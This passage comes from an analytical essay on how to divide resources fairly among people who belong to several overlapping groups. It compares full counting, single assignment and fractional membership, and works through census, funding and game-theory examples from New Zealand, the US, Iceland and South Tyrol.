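| Person | Full counting at both steps | Fractions for sizes only | Fractions for splitting only | Fractions at both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 36 | 30.8 | 24.8 | 20 |
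| Ben | 24 | 22.5 | 22.9 | 20 |
| Cai | 12 | 14.2 | 16.9 | 20 |
| Dee | 12 | 14.2 | 16.9 | 20 |
| Eli | 24 | 23.3 | 22.4 | 20 |
| Fay | 12 | 15 | 16 | 20 |

Single assignment can make double counting worse if the allocator uses it only to calculate group sizes and each group then splits its share among all its actual members. If religion comes first in the order, N1 and R each get 40, and N2 and V each get 20. Ana then gets 10 from N1, 20 from R and 10 from V. Her total of 40 is higher than it was with no correction.

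In this example, if every group splits its share evenly among its members, the allocator can equalize personal totals only by giving R and V nothing. Cai belongs only to N1, so for Cai to receive 20 units, N1 must have 80. Fay belongs only to N2, so for Fay to receive 20 units, N2 must have 40. Those two shares use up all 120 units.

### Why the fractions cancel

The result holds for any set of groups, and for people whose claims differ in strength. Let $m_i$ be the *moral weight* of person $i$, meaning how much that person's interests count in the allocation. It is 1 for everyone unless a rule says otherwise. The allocator divides this weight among the person's groups, crediting a part $f_{ig}$ to group $g$, so that the parts add up to the whole:

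$$\sum_g f_{ig} = m_i$$

The size of a group is the sum of the parts it receives, $F_g = \sum_i f_{ig}$. Adding up the sizes of all the groups means adding up every part of every person, so the sizes sum to the total moral weight, $M = \sum_j m_j$. With $Q$ units to divide in proportion to size, group $g$ gets $Q F_g / M$. It then gives person $i$ the fraction $f_{ig}/F_g$ of its share. The personal total is

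$$T_i = \sum_g \frac{Q F_g}{M} \cdot \frac{f_{ig}}{F_g} = \frac{Q}{M} \sum_g f_{ig} = Q \, \frac{m_i}{M}$$

The size of the group cancels out because it multiplies the group's share in the first step and divides it in the second. The proof uses only the fact that the fractions add up to $m_i$. Ana could assign nine tenths of her membership to V and a twentieth to each of her other groups, and she would still get 20 units.

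Any remaining inequality comes from the weights, where the allocator can see and defend it. If Fay's illness justifies a weight of 2, the total weight is 7, and Fay gets 34.3 units while the others get 17.1 each. An allocator who wants a person's clones to count together as one person can give two clones a weight of one half each. If the other five people keep a weight of 1, each clone gets 10 units. Neither adjustment depends on which groups anyone belongs to.

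The proof requires everyone to belong to at least one recognized group. A person who belongs to none has no group to assign their weight to and gets nothing, like the resident of Japan who is on no religious roll. The allocator can fix this by adding a group for people who belong to no other, or by paying them directly.

It also requires group shares to follow size. If the four groups insist on parity, at 30 units each, but divide their shares by membership fractions, Eli gets 28 units and Cai 10.6. Parity also lets people gain from the way the allocator draws up the list of groups. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, a paper on what demographic mix to expect among the characters that language models invent, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) observe that under equal weight per category, splitting a category raises its members' total weight even though the people are unchanged. If N2 broke up into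 two nations, one for Eli and one for Fay, parity among the five groups with per-head splits would raise Eli from 30 units to 36 and Fay from 15 to 24. When the allocator uses fractions at both steps and shares follow size, Eli and Fay each stay at 20.

### What the groups still decide

If every group divided its units among its members according to their membership fractions, the result would be the same as giving each person 20 units at the start. Groups matter only when they spend resources jointly, on a territory, a school or a temple. Membership then determines which groups direct a person's 20 units, but no longer affects how many units that person's claim is worth. For example, N1, R and V each direct a third of Ana's units.

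The fractions therefore still matter a great deal to groups, even though they don't affect personal totals. If Ana put all her weight into V, its share would rise from 16.7 units to 30, while N1 would fall to 50 and R to 10. Groups would also have a reason to discourage members from joining other groups. If Ana left V, she would count as half a member of N1 and half a member of R, which would raise N1's share to 60 and R's to 20 and lower V's to 10. Under full counting, R also loses when Ana joins V, because the extra membership lowers R's share from 26.7 units to 24. But R would lose just as much if Cai joined V instead, so it has no special reason to keep its own members out of other groups.

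Joint spending also makes the second step harder. Suppose R spends its 16.7 units on a temple that Ana and Eli use equally. Eli has contributed 10 units and Ana 6⅔, according to the fractions. If the allocator instead charges each of them 8⅓ because they use the temple equally, Ana's total becomes 21.7 and Eli's 18.3. The discrepancy is small here, but it would grow if everyone's groups spent most of their shares jointly and some members had far more affiliations than others.

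The most serious practical obstacle is probably that groups won't want to count a member as a fraction of a person. N1 would have to give Ana a third of what it gives Cai because she has a religion and a moral view that the allocator recognizes. Many states would refuse, and some constitutions would surely forbid it. N1 would also have to know about her other memberships, which she may prefer to keep private. An allocator could avoid both difficulties by holding an account of 20 units for each person, who would direct parts of it to groups. That seems the best way to apply the rule wherever the resource can pass through individual accounts.

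### New Zealand's ethnic counts

Statistical offices and funding agencies have long had to deal with people who belong to several groups. They usually handle only the first step, measuring the groups, and have no say in how a group's resources reach its members.

New Zealand's 2023 census counted 4,993,923 residents, who could each name more than one ethnic group. The counts for the six broad groups in Stats NZ's *2023 Census national data* (2024) add up to 5,724,336, or about 1.15 groups per resident. Counting each person in every group they name is full counting, which New Zealand calls *total response*. The main alternative there is *prioritised* output, a form of single assignment that counts each person only in whichever of their groups comes first on a fixed list.

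Te Whatu Ora's *HISO 10001:2017 Ethnicity Data Protocols*, the standard for New Zealand's health sector, puts Māori first in the priority order, followed by Pacific peoples, Asian, Middle Eastern, Latin American and African, other ethnicities, and finally European. This order is meant to keep the European majority from swamping small groups and groups that matter for policy. The health sector widely uses prioritised counts in funding calculations because each person appears once and the groups add up to the population. Te Whatu Ora notes that total response complicates dividing funds by population, but it also acknowledges that prioritising biases the statistics by over-representing some groups at the expense of others.

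The way a provider codes ethnicity can change which group a person is counted in. Fijian Indian is a single ethnicity within the Asian group, but some providers let people tick "Fijian" and "Indian" separately. Anyone who ticks both is then counted as Pacific after prioritisation, because Pacific peoples rank above Asian on the list. Te Whatu Ora warns that this has implications for funding formulas and tells providers to use the single code.

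Yao, Meissel and colleagues (2021), in *Classifying multiple ethnic identifications*, compared counting methods in samples of children, adolescents and adults. Among 6,149 children, whose mothers answered for them, 38% belonged to more than one broad ethnic group, as did 89% of those with Māori as one of their groups. Because so many Māori children have a second group, their share of any count depends heavily on the method. The reported combinations imply that Māori make up roughly a quarter of the children under prioritised counting, a sixth of all memberships under full counting, and an eighth of the total under equal fractions. If a fund for these children were divided according to the counts, the Māori share would be about half as large under equal fractions as under prioritised counting.

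New Zealand has not adopted fractions. Yao and colleagues excluded fractions from the comparison because they conflict with the official definition of ethnicity, under which a person can belong fully to several groups. They conclude that prioritised counting suits resource allocation in New Zealand because of the state's treaty obligations to Māori. They also say that total response increases the influence of the dominant group. The treaty gives a reason for Māori to have a larger share that is unrelated to double counting, and an allocator who accepts that reason could state the larger share openly instead of producing it through the counting method.

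Letting people choose their own main group has different problems. Yao and colleagues studied people with several ethnicities who were asked to name a main one. About 20% of adults and 23% of mothers answering for children didn't choose just one, compared with 4% of adolescents, whose only alternative was to say they couldn't choose. For 69% of the multi-ethnic children, the mother either named a different main group from the one on the official priority list or named no single main group. Using the main group roughly halved the Māori proportion among children and adolescents. Some people also find the question offensive, since in Māori culture choosing one group can mean refusing to acknowledge part of one's ancestry.

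Under prioritised counting, a group in the middle of the list keeps the members it shares with lower groups but loses those it shares with higher ones. *Ethnicity classification systems for public health surveys* applied the methods to 10,525 men in a survey on HIV. Total response counting gave 424 Pacific men, but prioritised counting gave only 351, presumably because the other 73 were also Māori. Only 201 of the men belonged to the Pacific group alone.

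The Ministry of Social Development switched its reports on benefit recipients from prioritised counting to total response in December 2021. According to the ministry's *Improving how we report ethnicity*, the change raised the European proportion in the June 2021 figures from 39% to 53% and the Pacific proportion from 9% to 12%. The Māori proportion stayed at 38% because the old method already counted everyone who named that group. Only about 12% of recipients named more than one group, so overlap can't explain the whole European increase of 14 percentage points. The ministry also replaced the category "New Zealand European" with the broader "European" at the same time.

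### Turning several races into one

Under US federal standards, people had to choose one race until 1997. The new standards let them choose several, which made it hard to compare new figures with old ones. *The Bridge Report*, by the Office of Management and Budget, which sets the standards, examined ways to convert multiple answers back into single ones. Its aim was to reproduce the answers people would have given to the old question, so a method could do well by its criteria and still be a poor way to divide resources. But it is easy to see who gains from each method.

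| Method | 100 people who mark White and American Indian | 100 people who mark Black and American Indian |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest group | 100 American Indian | 100 American Indian |
| Largest group other than White | 100 American Indian | 100 Black |
| Largest group | 100 White | 100 Black |
| Equal fractions | 50 to each | 50 to each |
| All inclusive | 100 to each | 100 to each |

The choice of method affects American Indians most because they are a small group and many of them also report another race. Assigning people to their smallest group counts everyone who marks American Indian and another race as American Indian, while assigning them to their largest group counts none of them that way. OMB also describes a plurality method, which uses a health survey that asked multiracial people for their main race. If 60% of those who marked White and American Indian gave American Indian as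 their main race, the method would count everyone who marked both as American Indian. A variant of fractional counting would instead credit 0.6 of each person to American Indian and 0.4 to White.

The allocator can also assign each person to one race at random, using the fractions as probabilities. On average, this gives almost the same group sizes as fractional counting, without counting anyone as a fraction of a member. OMB points out that such a lottery can get the totals right and still misclassify many individuals. For small groups, the totals can also vary a lot. If a lottery assigned each of the six people to one group, R would have no members whenever Ana and Eli were both assigned to other groups, which has a probability of 2/3 × 1/2, or one in three. With thousands of members, the chance of a result that bad would be negligible.

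Counting only the people who name a race alone gives the group's lowest possible size, and counting everyone who names it gives the highest. In the running example, N1's size lies between 2 and 4, and R's lies between 0 and 2. The choice of count can change which group is larger. In the 2020 census, 49.9 million people marked "Some Other Race" and 46.9 million marked Black, alone or with another race, according to the Census Bureau (2024). But among people who marked only one race, about 41 million marked Black and 28 million marked "Some Other Race".

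OMB's guidance on civil rights enforcement, OMB (2000), uses methods that require neither fractional nor double counting of individuals. The current standard, OMB (2024), encourages agencies to report everyone who names a group, to report common combinations separately, or to put everyone with several answers into one multiracial category. The third method counts each person once, but OMB warns that the multiracial category may absorb more than half of American Indians and more than half of Pacific Islanders, so agencies must pair it with another method. The standard also prohibits using the categories to determine eligibility for federal programs.

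### Papers with authors in several countries

People who rank countries by scientific output face the same choice. A paper with authors in three countries adds one to each country's total under full counting, and a third under fractional counting by country. The Nature Index, a database of articles in selected journals, publishes both full and fractional counts, which it calls "Count" and "Share".

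Countries that collaborate a lot do better under full counting. Suppose a small country publishes 100 papers, 70 of them with one foreign partner country, and a large country publishes 1,000, 250 of them with one foreign partner country. Fractional counting gives the small country 30 + 35 = 65 papers and the large one 750 + 125 = 875. The small country loses 35% of its count and the large one 12.5%. Small countries usually have fewer potential partners at home, so switching to fractional counting tends to hurt them.

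The result also depends on whether the ranking divides a paper by country or by author. If a paper has nine authors in the United States and one in Kenya, dividing it by country gives Kenya half a paper, while dividing it by author, as the Nature Index does, gives Kenya a tenth. Either way, fractional counting can make collaboration look like a loss. A country that adds a foreign partner to a paper it would have published anyway loses part of its credit, just as R loses part of Ana when she joins V. The partner may improve the paper, but a count of papers doesn't measure that.

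### Housing grants where tribal areas overlap

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) distributes the Indian Housing Block Grant to Native American tribes using a formula based partly on how many American Indian and Alaska Native people live in each tribe's area and on their housing needs. Where two tribes' areas overlap, full counting would give both tribes money for the same residents.

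HUD's regulations instead divide the funds for the overlapping territory according to each tribe's share of the population there and its commitment to serve that share. Suppose the territory generates $1 million, and one tribe has 3,000 members there and the other 1,000. If both commit to serving their shares, they get $750,000 and $250,000. Both get less than if each were paid the full million, and the tribe with fewer local members loses more. If one of the tribes has only state recognition, the federally recognized tribe receives funds first, up to a cap based on its population, and the other gets what is left.

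People enrolled in both tribes would still count twice in the membership figures, so the regulations leave them out. This is simpler than dividing each person between the tribes, but it can reduce a small tribe's share. If 500 people in the example belong to both tribes, leaving them out gives the smaller tribe 500 of the remaining 3,000 members, or 17% of the money. Counting them as half a member of each tribe would give it 750 of 3,500, or 21%, compared with 25% if they count fully in both.

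The formula must also either include or exclude people who report American Indian and another race. Excluding them favors tribes in areas where few people report several races, and including them favors the other tribes. In a series of annual appropriations acts, Congress has told HUD to calculate each tribe's grant both ways and pay the larger amount. Since the larger amounts can add up to more than the appropriation, HUD may have to scale them down. A tribe whose two figures are nearly the same can then receive less than either method would have given it.

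## Deciding how much of a person belongs to each group

With membership fractions at both steps, Ana always receives 20 units, and the fractions determine only which groups spend them. Suppose N1 wants to dam a valley and V wants to keep it wild. With equal fractions, 6⅔ of Ana's units go toward the dam and another 6⅔ toward stopping it. If she counted entirely in V, all 20 would go toward stopping it.

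Membership fractions can also determine how much say Ana has in each group. Ana and Ben oppose the dam, while Cai and Dee support it. If N1 gives each member one vote, the result is a tie, although Cai and Dee bring 40 of N1's 56.7 units and Ana and Ben bring only 16.7. Ana and Ben also control everything V has. Votes are now being double counted, since Ana has a whole vote in each of three groups and Cai has only one. Weighting N1's votes by membership fractions removes the double counting, and the dam is approved by 2 votes to 5/6. Whole votes may still be right for decisions such as N1's criminal law, which affects Ana as much as Cai.

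An allocator can set everyone's fractions equal, ask people what they should be, or infer them from data.

### Equal fractions

Equal fractions require only a complete list of each person's recognized groups. Ana can shift her weight only by joining or leaving groups. Whoever draws up the list has more influence, because recognizing a near-copy of V would move more of her weight to that outlook. Equal fractions also put some of her weight behind each side of the dispute over the valley, even if she cares far more about one.

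Ana may be afraid to admit that she belongs to R. Under full counting, leaving R off her list would lower her total from 36 units to 26.7. With fractions at both steps, she would count as half a member of N1 and half a member of V and still get 20 units, but R's share would fall from 16.7 units to the 10 that Eli brings. A persecuted religion would have the least to spend, because its members have the most reason to hide their membership.

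### Declared fractions

The allocator could instead ask Ana for three numbers that add up to one. If she answers 0.1 for N1, 0.2 for R and 0.7 for V, she directs 2 units to N1, 4 to R and 14 to V. This lets her stop paying for most of the dam, and no official has to judge what matters to her. Some people will find the question hard or offensive, as some New Zealanders did when researchers asked them to name one main ethnic group. Equal fractions could be the default for anyone who doesn't answer.

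People may also answer strategically. Suppose a temple needs 12 units, and Ana and Eli both want it. If Ana expects Eli to give R 10 units, she needs to give only 2 and can put her other 18 into V. Each still has 20 units in total, but Eli has supplied 10 of the temple's 12. If Eli reasons the same way and also gives 2, the temple isn't built. The fraction Ana declares for R therefore depends partly on what she expects Eli to do.

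A group can also attract members by offering to pass on the money it receives for them. Icelanders register their religion with the state, which uses taxes to pay recognized religious bodies a fee for each registered member. The Guardian reported in 2015 that more than 3,100 people, almost 1% of the population, had registered as Zuists within two weeks. Zuism is a movement that worships ancient Sumerian gods, and it had promised to refund the fee, worth about $80 a year, to its members. Iceland Monitor's *Over 3000 Icelanders turn to Zuist religion* (2016) cites National Registry figures showing that 3,176 people left the national church for Zuism in 2015. The tax authorities replied that any refunds would be subject to income tax.

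The Zuists wanted to abolish state funding of religion, so many of these registrations were presumably a protest as well as a way to get $80. Whether a refund group is an abuse depends on what the shares are for. If Ana is entitled to 20 units anyway, a group that gives them back to her takes nothing from Cai. But if the allocator pays groups so that people will have shared temples and schools, it would have to require groups to spend the money jointly.

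South Tyrol, an Italian province with German, Italian and Ladin speakers, divides public jobs and money for welfare and culture among the three groups in proportion to how many people declare that they belong to each, according to Eurac Research's *Multilingualism*. To claim a benefit reserved for a group, a person must also file an individual declaration with a court. Nobody can declare two groups, and Eurac Research's *Autonomy Report* (2025) explains that there has never been a multilingual option. People who feel they belong to none of the three can say so, but must then attach themselves to one. The politician Alexander Langer, who advocated for people from mixed-language families, called these categories "ethnic cages". Fractions would let someone with a German-speaking mother and an Italian-speaking father count half toward the size of each group, but the province would still need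 a rule for whether that person could take a job reserved for one of them.

South Tyrol now collects the two kinds of declaration separately. Every ten years, citizens make an anonymous declaration that sets the size of the groups. Named individual declarations determine access to jobs, and the province restricts changes to them so that people can't switch groups for convenience. A former official at the provincial statistics institute told Eurac Research that anonymity had resolved the complaint about opportunistic declarations in the count, but that the data protection authority still worried about the named forms. Because the declarations are separate, nobody can check that a person declares the same group both times, so someone could enlarge one group in the count and apply for a job through another.

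An allocator that holds an account for each person could keep declarations secret and show each group only the total it receives. This would protect Ana from N1, which might otherwise punish citizens who give their weight to V. But members of a very small group could still work out her share from the total. If R receives 14 units and Eli gave 10, he knows that Ana gave 4.

### Asking other people

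An allocator worried about false declarations could ask other people which groups a person belongs to. Economists study this as *group identification*. *Manipulative Attacks and Group Identification* (2022) describes consent rules, under which a person who claims to be a member counts as one only if enough people agree. Such a rule might stop one person acting alone, but it might not stop a large group, such as 3,000 Zuists, whose members could vouch for each other.

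Cho and Park (2017), in *Fractional Group Identification*, extended consent rules to fractional membership. Each person assigns each member of the population, themselves included, to a group. A person's own answer determines a fraction $w$ of their membership, and each of the other $n-1$ people determines $(1-w)/(n-1)$ of it. With six people and $w = 1/2$, each of the others determines a tenth of Ana's membership. Suppose Ana and Ben assign her to V, Eli assigns her to R, and Cai, Dee and Fay assign her to N1. She then counts as 0.6 in V, 0.1 in R and 0.3 in N1.

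Cho and Park prove that no other rules satisfy four conditions. Two of them are that people's names make no difference and that the fractions for a group depend only on opinions about who belongs to that group. Cho and Ju had shown in *Multinary group identification* that when each person must belong wholly to a single group, self-identification is the only rule that satisfies much the same conditions.

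The fractions in this model come from disagreement among respondents. Ana can name only one group for herself, so if $w$ were 1 she would count wholly in V, however divided she felt. Cho and Park didn't ask for fractional opinions because everyone would have to state a full set of fractions for everyone else, which is a heavy burden in a large population. An allocator can avoid most of that burden by asking people only about themselves. Fioravanti and Tohmé (2019), in *Fuzzy Group Identification Problems*, do let people state degrees of membership for themselves and others, and find that this removes some earlier impossibility results. But their model concerns one group at a time, so Ana's degrees in N1, R and V need not add up to one.

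Asking other people makes manipulation easier when resources depend on the answers. In the example, each person who assigns Ana to N1 gives N1 another 2 units, so Cai and Dee have a reason to name it. Cho and Saporiti (2015), in *Incentives, Fairness, and Efficiency in Group Identification*, look for rules that give people no reason to lie, but they derive each person's preferences from that person's opinions about who belongs. Cai may want N1 to be large regardless of whether Cai thinks Ana belongs to it. The method is also bad for anyone who wants to keep a membership private, because Eli's answer reveals that Ana practises R.

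### Inferred fractions

The US National Center for Health Statistics had to infer fractions after the 2000 census let people mark several races. Most death records still listed one race, so the agency needed single-race population counts to calculate death rates. It used people's answers about their main race from the same health survey as OMB's plurality method. Parker, Schenker and colleagues (2004), in *Bridging Between Two Standards for Collecting Information on Race and Ethnicity*, report the answers:

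| Races marked | Chose the first | Chose the second | Chose neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Indian and White | 21% | 74% | 5% |
| American Indian and Black | 13% | 79% | 8% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander and White | 40% | 41% | 19% |
| Black and White | 45% | 27% | 28% |

Equal fractions would be close to these survey answers for people who are both White and Asian or Pacific Islander, but would credit American Indians with far more than the survey did. American Indians made up 1.21% of the population under equal fractions and 1.06% under the agency's method. If a fund were divided by population, they would receive about an eighth less under the agency's method than under equal fractions.

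To get fractions that add up to one, the agency dropped respondents who named no main race and rescaled the rest. Among people who marked American Indian, Black and White, 57% named none and 28% chose Black, which became 64% after rescaling. People who named no main race therefore get the same fractions as those who named one, even though they fit a single category least well. This makes sense for death rates, but it is a poor justification for letting one group represent someone who declined to put it first.

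The agency also adjusted the fractions for age, sex, Hispanic origin, region and the racial makeup of the county. As a result, the share of people reporting both Black and White that it assigned to White ranged from nearly zero in some states to more than half in others. Someone in Ana's position can hardly manipulate such a model, since she can't change her age or her county's population, but the analyst who picks the variables can. If most people who resemble Ana put their nation first, most of her units go to the dam, even if she opposes it.

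Fractions could follow a person's behavior more closely, using attendance at services, hours of volunteering or donations. But people can change their behavior once money depends on it, and R could pay people to attend. Behavior also depends on circumstances. Ana might attend every week because her mother needs a lift, or stay away because the temple is far off or the police watch it. Inferring from her phone's location that she practises R would also reveal a membership she left off her form. Declared fractions, kept secret and with equal fractions as the default, seem better than inferred ones for deciding who spends a person's units. Inference is more useful for statistics, where a wrong guess about one person does little harm.

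### Fractions from working together

Riday, Shajalal and Stevens (2026), in *A Characterized Softmax for Distributing Standing Across Multiple Affiliations*, take a person's groups as known and ask how to distribute the person's "standing" across them. They infer the fraction for each group from how much the person adds to, or duplicates, what fellow members contribute.

They start from a *cooperative game*, which assigns a value $v(S)$ to every set $S$ of people, equal to what those people could produce together. The *pairwise interaction term* is the value of two people together minus what each is worth alone:

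$$\phi_{ij} = v(\{i,j\}) - v(\{i\}) - v(\{j\})$$

Suppose two legislators could each pass three bills alone. If they could pass eight together, the term is +2, and Riday and colleagues call the pair synergistic. If they could pass only five together because they sponsor some of the same bills, the term is −1, and the pair is redundant.

The *group signal* adds up a person's terms with all the other members of a group:

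$$c_{ig} = \sum_{k \in g,\; k \neq i} \phi_{ik}$$

Dividing each signal by the sum of the person's signals works when all of them are positive. But if a person has a positive signal with one group and a negative signal with another, dividing both by the same number always makes one of the fractions negative. The largest fraction can also go to the group where the person is most redundant. For example, signals of 1 and −3 add up to −2, so the fractions are −0.5 and 1.5, and the group with the negative signal gets more.

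Riday and colleagues therefore turn each signal into a positive number before dividing, using the *softmax* function:

$$w_{ig} = \frac{e^{\beta c_{ig}}}{\sum_{h} e^{\beta c_{ih}}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over the person's own groups, so the fractions are always positive and add up to one. The parameter $\beta$, called the temperature in the paper, controls how strongly the fractions respond to differences between signals. When $\beta$ is close to zero, the fractions are almost equal, and when it is large, nearly all the weight goes to the group with the highest signal.

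Riday and colleagues give an example with six legislators on three committees. Finance has legislators 1, 2 and 3; Budget has 2, 3 and 4; and Rules has 3, 5 and 6. Legislator 3 sits on all three committees and has interaction terms of 0.40 with legislator 1, 0.50 with 2, −0.40 with 4, −0.30 with 5 and 0.15 with 6. The signal for Finance is 0.40 + 0.50 = 0.90, for Budget 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10, and for Rules −0.30 + 0.15 = −0.15. Riday and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1, and the table adds two other values for comparison.

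| Legislator 3 | Finance | Budget | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group signal | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.15 |
| Signal divided by the sum | 1.06 | 0.12 | −0.18 |
| Softmax, β = 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Softmax, β = 1 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Softmax, β = 3 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

If legislator 3 became less redundant with legislator 5, so that their term rose from −0.30 to −0.10, the fraction for Rules would rise from 0.19 to 0.23.

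### Why the rule has to be exponential

Many other functions turn signals into positive numbers. Riday and colleagues prove that only exponentials satisfy five requirements:

- **Universal validity:** each of a person's groups gets a positive fraction, and the fractions add up to one.
- **Continuity:** a tiny change in an interaction term causes only a tiny change in the fractions.
- **Independence of irrelevant groups:** the ratio between a person's fractions for Finance and Budget is the same whether or not Rules is also on the list.
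- **Value sufficiency:** a group's weight depends only on its signal, through one function that applies to all of the person's groups, so the group's name makes no difference.
- **Decomposability:** if the other members of a group are split into two sets, the weight for the whole signal equals the weights for the two parts multiplied together.

Validity, independence and value sufficiency imply that each fraction is $u(c_{ig})$ divided by the sum of such terms, for some positive function $u$. Decomposability also implies that $u(x+y) = u(x)\,u(y)$, so $u(2) = u(1)^2$, $u(3) = u(1)^3$ and $u(1/2) = u(1)^{1/2}$. Continuity determines the values in between, so $u(x)$ must be $e^{\beta x}$.

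At this stage $\beta$ could still be zero, which gives equal fractions, or negative, which favors the groups where a person is most redundant. A sixth requirement, *monotonicity*, makes $\beta$ positive. If a person's synergy with a member of a group increases, the fraction for that group must also increase, provided the person has another group to which that member doesn't belong. A seventh requirement makes $\beta$ the same for everyone, but the proof doesn't determine its value.

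The fractions depend mostly on decomposability, which Riday and colleagues acknowledge is a modeling choice. Without it, an allocator could use $u(x) = 2 + \arctan(x)$, which they also discuss, and legislator 3's fractions would be 0.41, 0.31 and 0.28. They motivate the requirement by analogy with independent pieces of evidence, whose likelihoods multiply. But likelihoods multiply when someone is working out whether a claim is true, and legislator 3 is known to sit on all three committees, so the analogy gives little reason to prefer 0.56 to 0.41.

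### People outside the proof

The proof covers only people who belong to at least two groups, one of which has at least two other members, including someone who shares no other group with the person. Having two other members makes it possible to split the signal into parts. The member who shares no other group with the person makes it possible to vary one signal while holding the others fixed.

In the running example, this covers Ana and Ben, because N1 is large enough and Cai shares no other group with either of them. It doesn't cover Eli, who has one fellow member in N2 and one in R. The softmax still gives Eli valid fractions, but other rules satisfy the requirements too. If his signals were 1 for N2 and 0 for R, the softmax with $\beta = 1$ would put 0.73 of him in N2, and the arctangent rule would put 0.58. Cai, Dee and Fay each belong to only one group, so any valid rule assigns all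 their weight to that group.

Two groups with the same other members always have the same signal. The softmax then splits a person equally between them at every $\beta$, which is reasonable when the interactions don't distinguish them.

### Whether cooperation measures belonging

The effect of setting $\beta$ to 1 depends on the units of value. Suppose the signals in the committee example are in dollars. Recorded in cents, they would be 90, 10 and −15, and with $\beta$ still at 1, legislator 3 would belong almost entirely to Finance. Riday and colleagues point out that dividing $\beta$ by 100 would undo the change. An allocator still has to choose $\beta$ for some unit, and in doing so decides whether people count as divided among groups or as belonging to one.

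Group size also affects the fractions, because the signal is a sum over the other members. Suppose Ana has a term of 0.5 with each other person in her groups. Her signal is 1.5 for N1, which has three other members, and 0.5 for each of R and V, which have one each. With $\beta = 1$, N1 gets 58% of her, although she works equally well with everyone. If every term were −0.5, N1 would get only 16%. In a nation of millions, small effects of the same sign would add up to a very large signal and push her fraction for that group to nearly one or nearly zero.

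The formula itself does some double counting. Legislator 2 sits on both Finance and Budget, so the 0.50 term between legislators 2 and 3 counts in full toward both committees' signals. If half of it went to each committee, the signals would be 0.65, −0.15 and −0.15, and Budget would tie with Rules at about 0.24.

The inputs would also be hard to find. Riday and colleagues made up the numbers in the committee example to illustrate the arithmetic, and they treat the interaction terms as known. An allocator would have to estimate what every pair of fellow members could produce alone and together, and a nation of a million people has about 500 billion pairs. Members could also change the estimates by working badly with some colleagues and well with others. When a project needs three people and no pair can achieve anything, all the pairwise terms are zero, so the rule does not count the cooperation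 among the three.

Even perfect estimates might be weak evidence about identity or moral claims. Ana and Ben hold the same moral view, so they may well do the same things to promote it, which would make them redundant. The rule would then move Ana's weight away from V because she agrees with Ben, its other member. A sick person who produces nothing with anyone would get equal fractions, however devout they were. The rule is more plausible for dividing credit among research teams or committees, whose purpose is closer to productive cooperation.

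### Older games with overlapping groups

Game theorists had already studied players who belong to several groups. The *Shapley value* assigns each player their average contribution over all the orders in which the players could join, and the *Owen value* adapts it to players organized into separate unions. *Configuration values* (Albizuri, Aurrecoechea and Zarzuelo, 2006) extends the Owen value to overlapping unions. Riday and colleagues discuss Owen's restriction to one union per player but don't mention this extension. A later version in *Values and coalition configurations* gives each player-union pair its own positive weight.

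These methods solve a different problem, because they determine what each player gets. An allocator who used them would replace the equal total of 20 units with amounts based on contribution. The weighted version can show how a choice of weights affects what people receive, but the allocator still has to choose the weights.

Another approach lets the players choose the fractions themselves. *Cooperative Games with Overlapping Coalitions* (Chalkiadakis, Elkind and colleagues, 2010) introduced a model in which players divide their resources among several coalitions. An outcome is in the *core* if, roughly, no set of players could do better by rearranging what they contribute. This is close to declared fractions with binding agreements. Suppose Ana and Eli each value the temple at more than 6 units, but neither would pay 12 for it alone. If both give nothing to R, the outcome is unstable, because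 both would gain by agreeing to pay 6 each. The agreement would solve the free-rider problem without anyone measuring how much of Ana belongs to R. It is easy to find with two people and one temple, but finding stable arrangements is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently.

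## Counting each person once for each kind of group

An allocator can give nations, religions and moral views a separate pot each, so that N1 competes for units only with N2. Ana then counts as one whole person in every pot, and the allocator doesn't have to decide how to divide her among her nation, her religion and her moral view.

### Three pots of 40

Suppose the allocator splits the 120 units into three equal pots, one for each kind of group, and divides each pot among the groups of that kind in proportion to their size. All six people have a nation, so each gets 40/6, or 6⅔, units from the nation pot. Only Ana and Eli have a recognized religion, so they get 20 units each from the religion pot. Ana and Ben get 20 each from the pot for moral views. In total, Ana gets 46.7 units and Cai gets 6.7.

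The pots have made the inequality worse. Ana had three times as much as Cai under full counting and now has seven times as much. If each group splits its share evenly and nobody belongs to two groups of the same kind, a person's total is

$$T_i = \sum_{c} \frac{Q_c}{P_c}$$

$Q_c$ is the size of the pot for kind $c$, and $P_c$ is the number of people who belong to a recognized group of that kind. The sum runs over the kinds in which person $i$ belongs to such a group. The fewer people a pot covers, the more each person gets.

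The allocator can correct this by adding a *residual group* to each pot for everyone who belongs to no recognized group of that kind. Ben, Cai, Dee and Fay form the residual group for religion, and Cai, Dee, Eli and Fay form the one for moral views. Each pot then covers all six people, and each person gets 6⅔ units from each of the three pots, or 20 in total.

| Person | One pool, full counting | Three pots, recognized groups only | Three pots with residual groups |
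|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 36 | 46.7 | 20 |
| Ben | 24 | 26.7 | 20 |
| Cai | 12 | 6.7 | 20 |
| Dee | 12 | 6.7 | 20 |
| Eli | 24 | 26.7 | 20 |
| Fay | 12 | 6.7 | 20 |

This method has a practical advantage over fractional counting in a single pool. N1 can give each of its four members 6⅔ units without knowing their religions or moral views, and it doesn't have to count Ana as a third of a citizen. It also loses nothing when a member joins R or V, so it has no reason to discourage members from joining.

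R does much worse, because its share falls from 40 units to 13.3 when the residual group takes the other 26.7. Its members might object that two thirds of a pot for religions now goes to people who have no recognized religion. If the pot exists to pay for places of worship, the objection has some merit, and the allocator would do better to fund those places directly. But if the pot is one part of what each person is due, Cai has the same claim on it as Ana.

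Someone also has to decide how a residual group spends its units. Ben, Cai, Dee and Fay may include an atheist and a follower of a religion too small for the allocator's list, so they have little reason to build anything together. Paying each of them 6⅔ units directly seems simplest. The allocator could instead send the money to their nations, raising N1's share to 60 units, but N1 would then have to spend more on Cai than on Ana to keep their totals equal.

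### How large each pot should be

With residual groups in place, the sizes of the pots don't affect personal totals. If the nation pot held 80 units and the other two held 20 each, everyone would still receive 20. But N1's share would rise from 26.7 units to 53.3, and R's would fall from 13.3 to 6.7, too little for a temple that costs 12.

The arithmetic would work just as well with pots of sizes other than 40. Equal pots in effect give every person a membership fraction of one third for each kind of group, whether they care about all three or only one. The allocator could let people choose how to divide their 20 units among the pots, but then people would be declaring their own fractions again, with the same strategic behavior as before.

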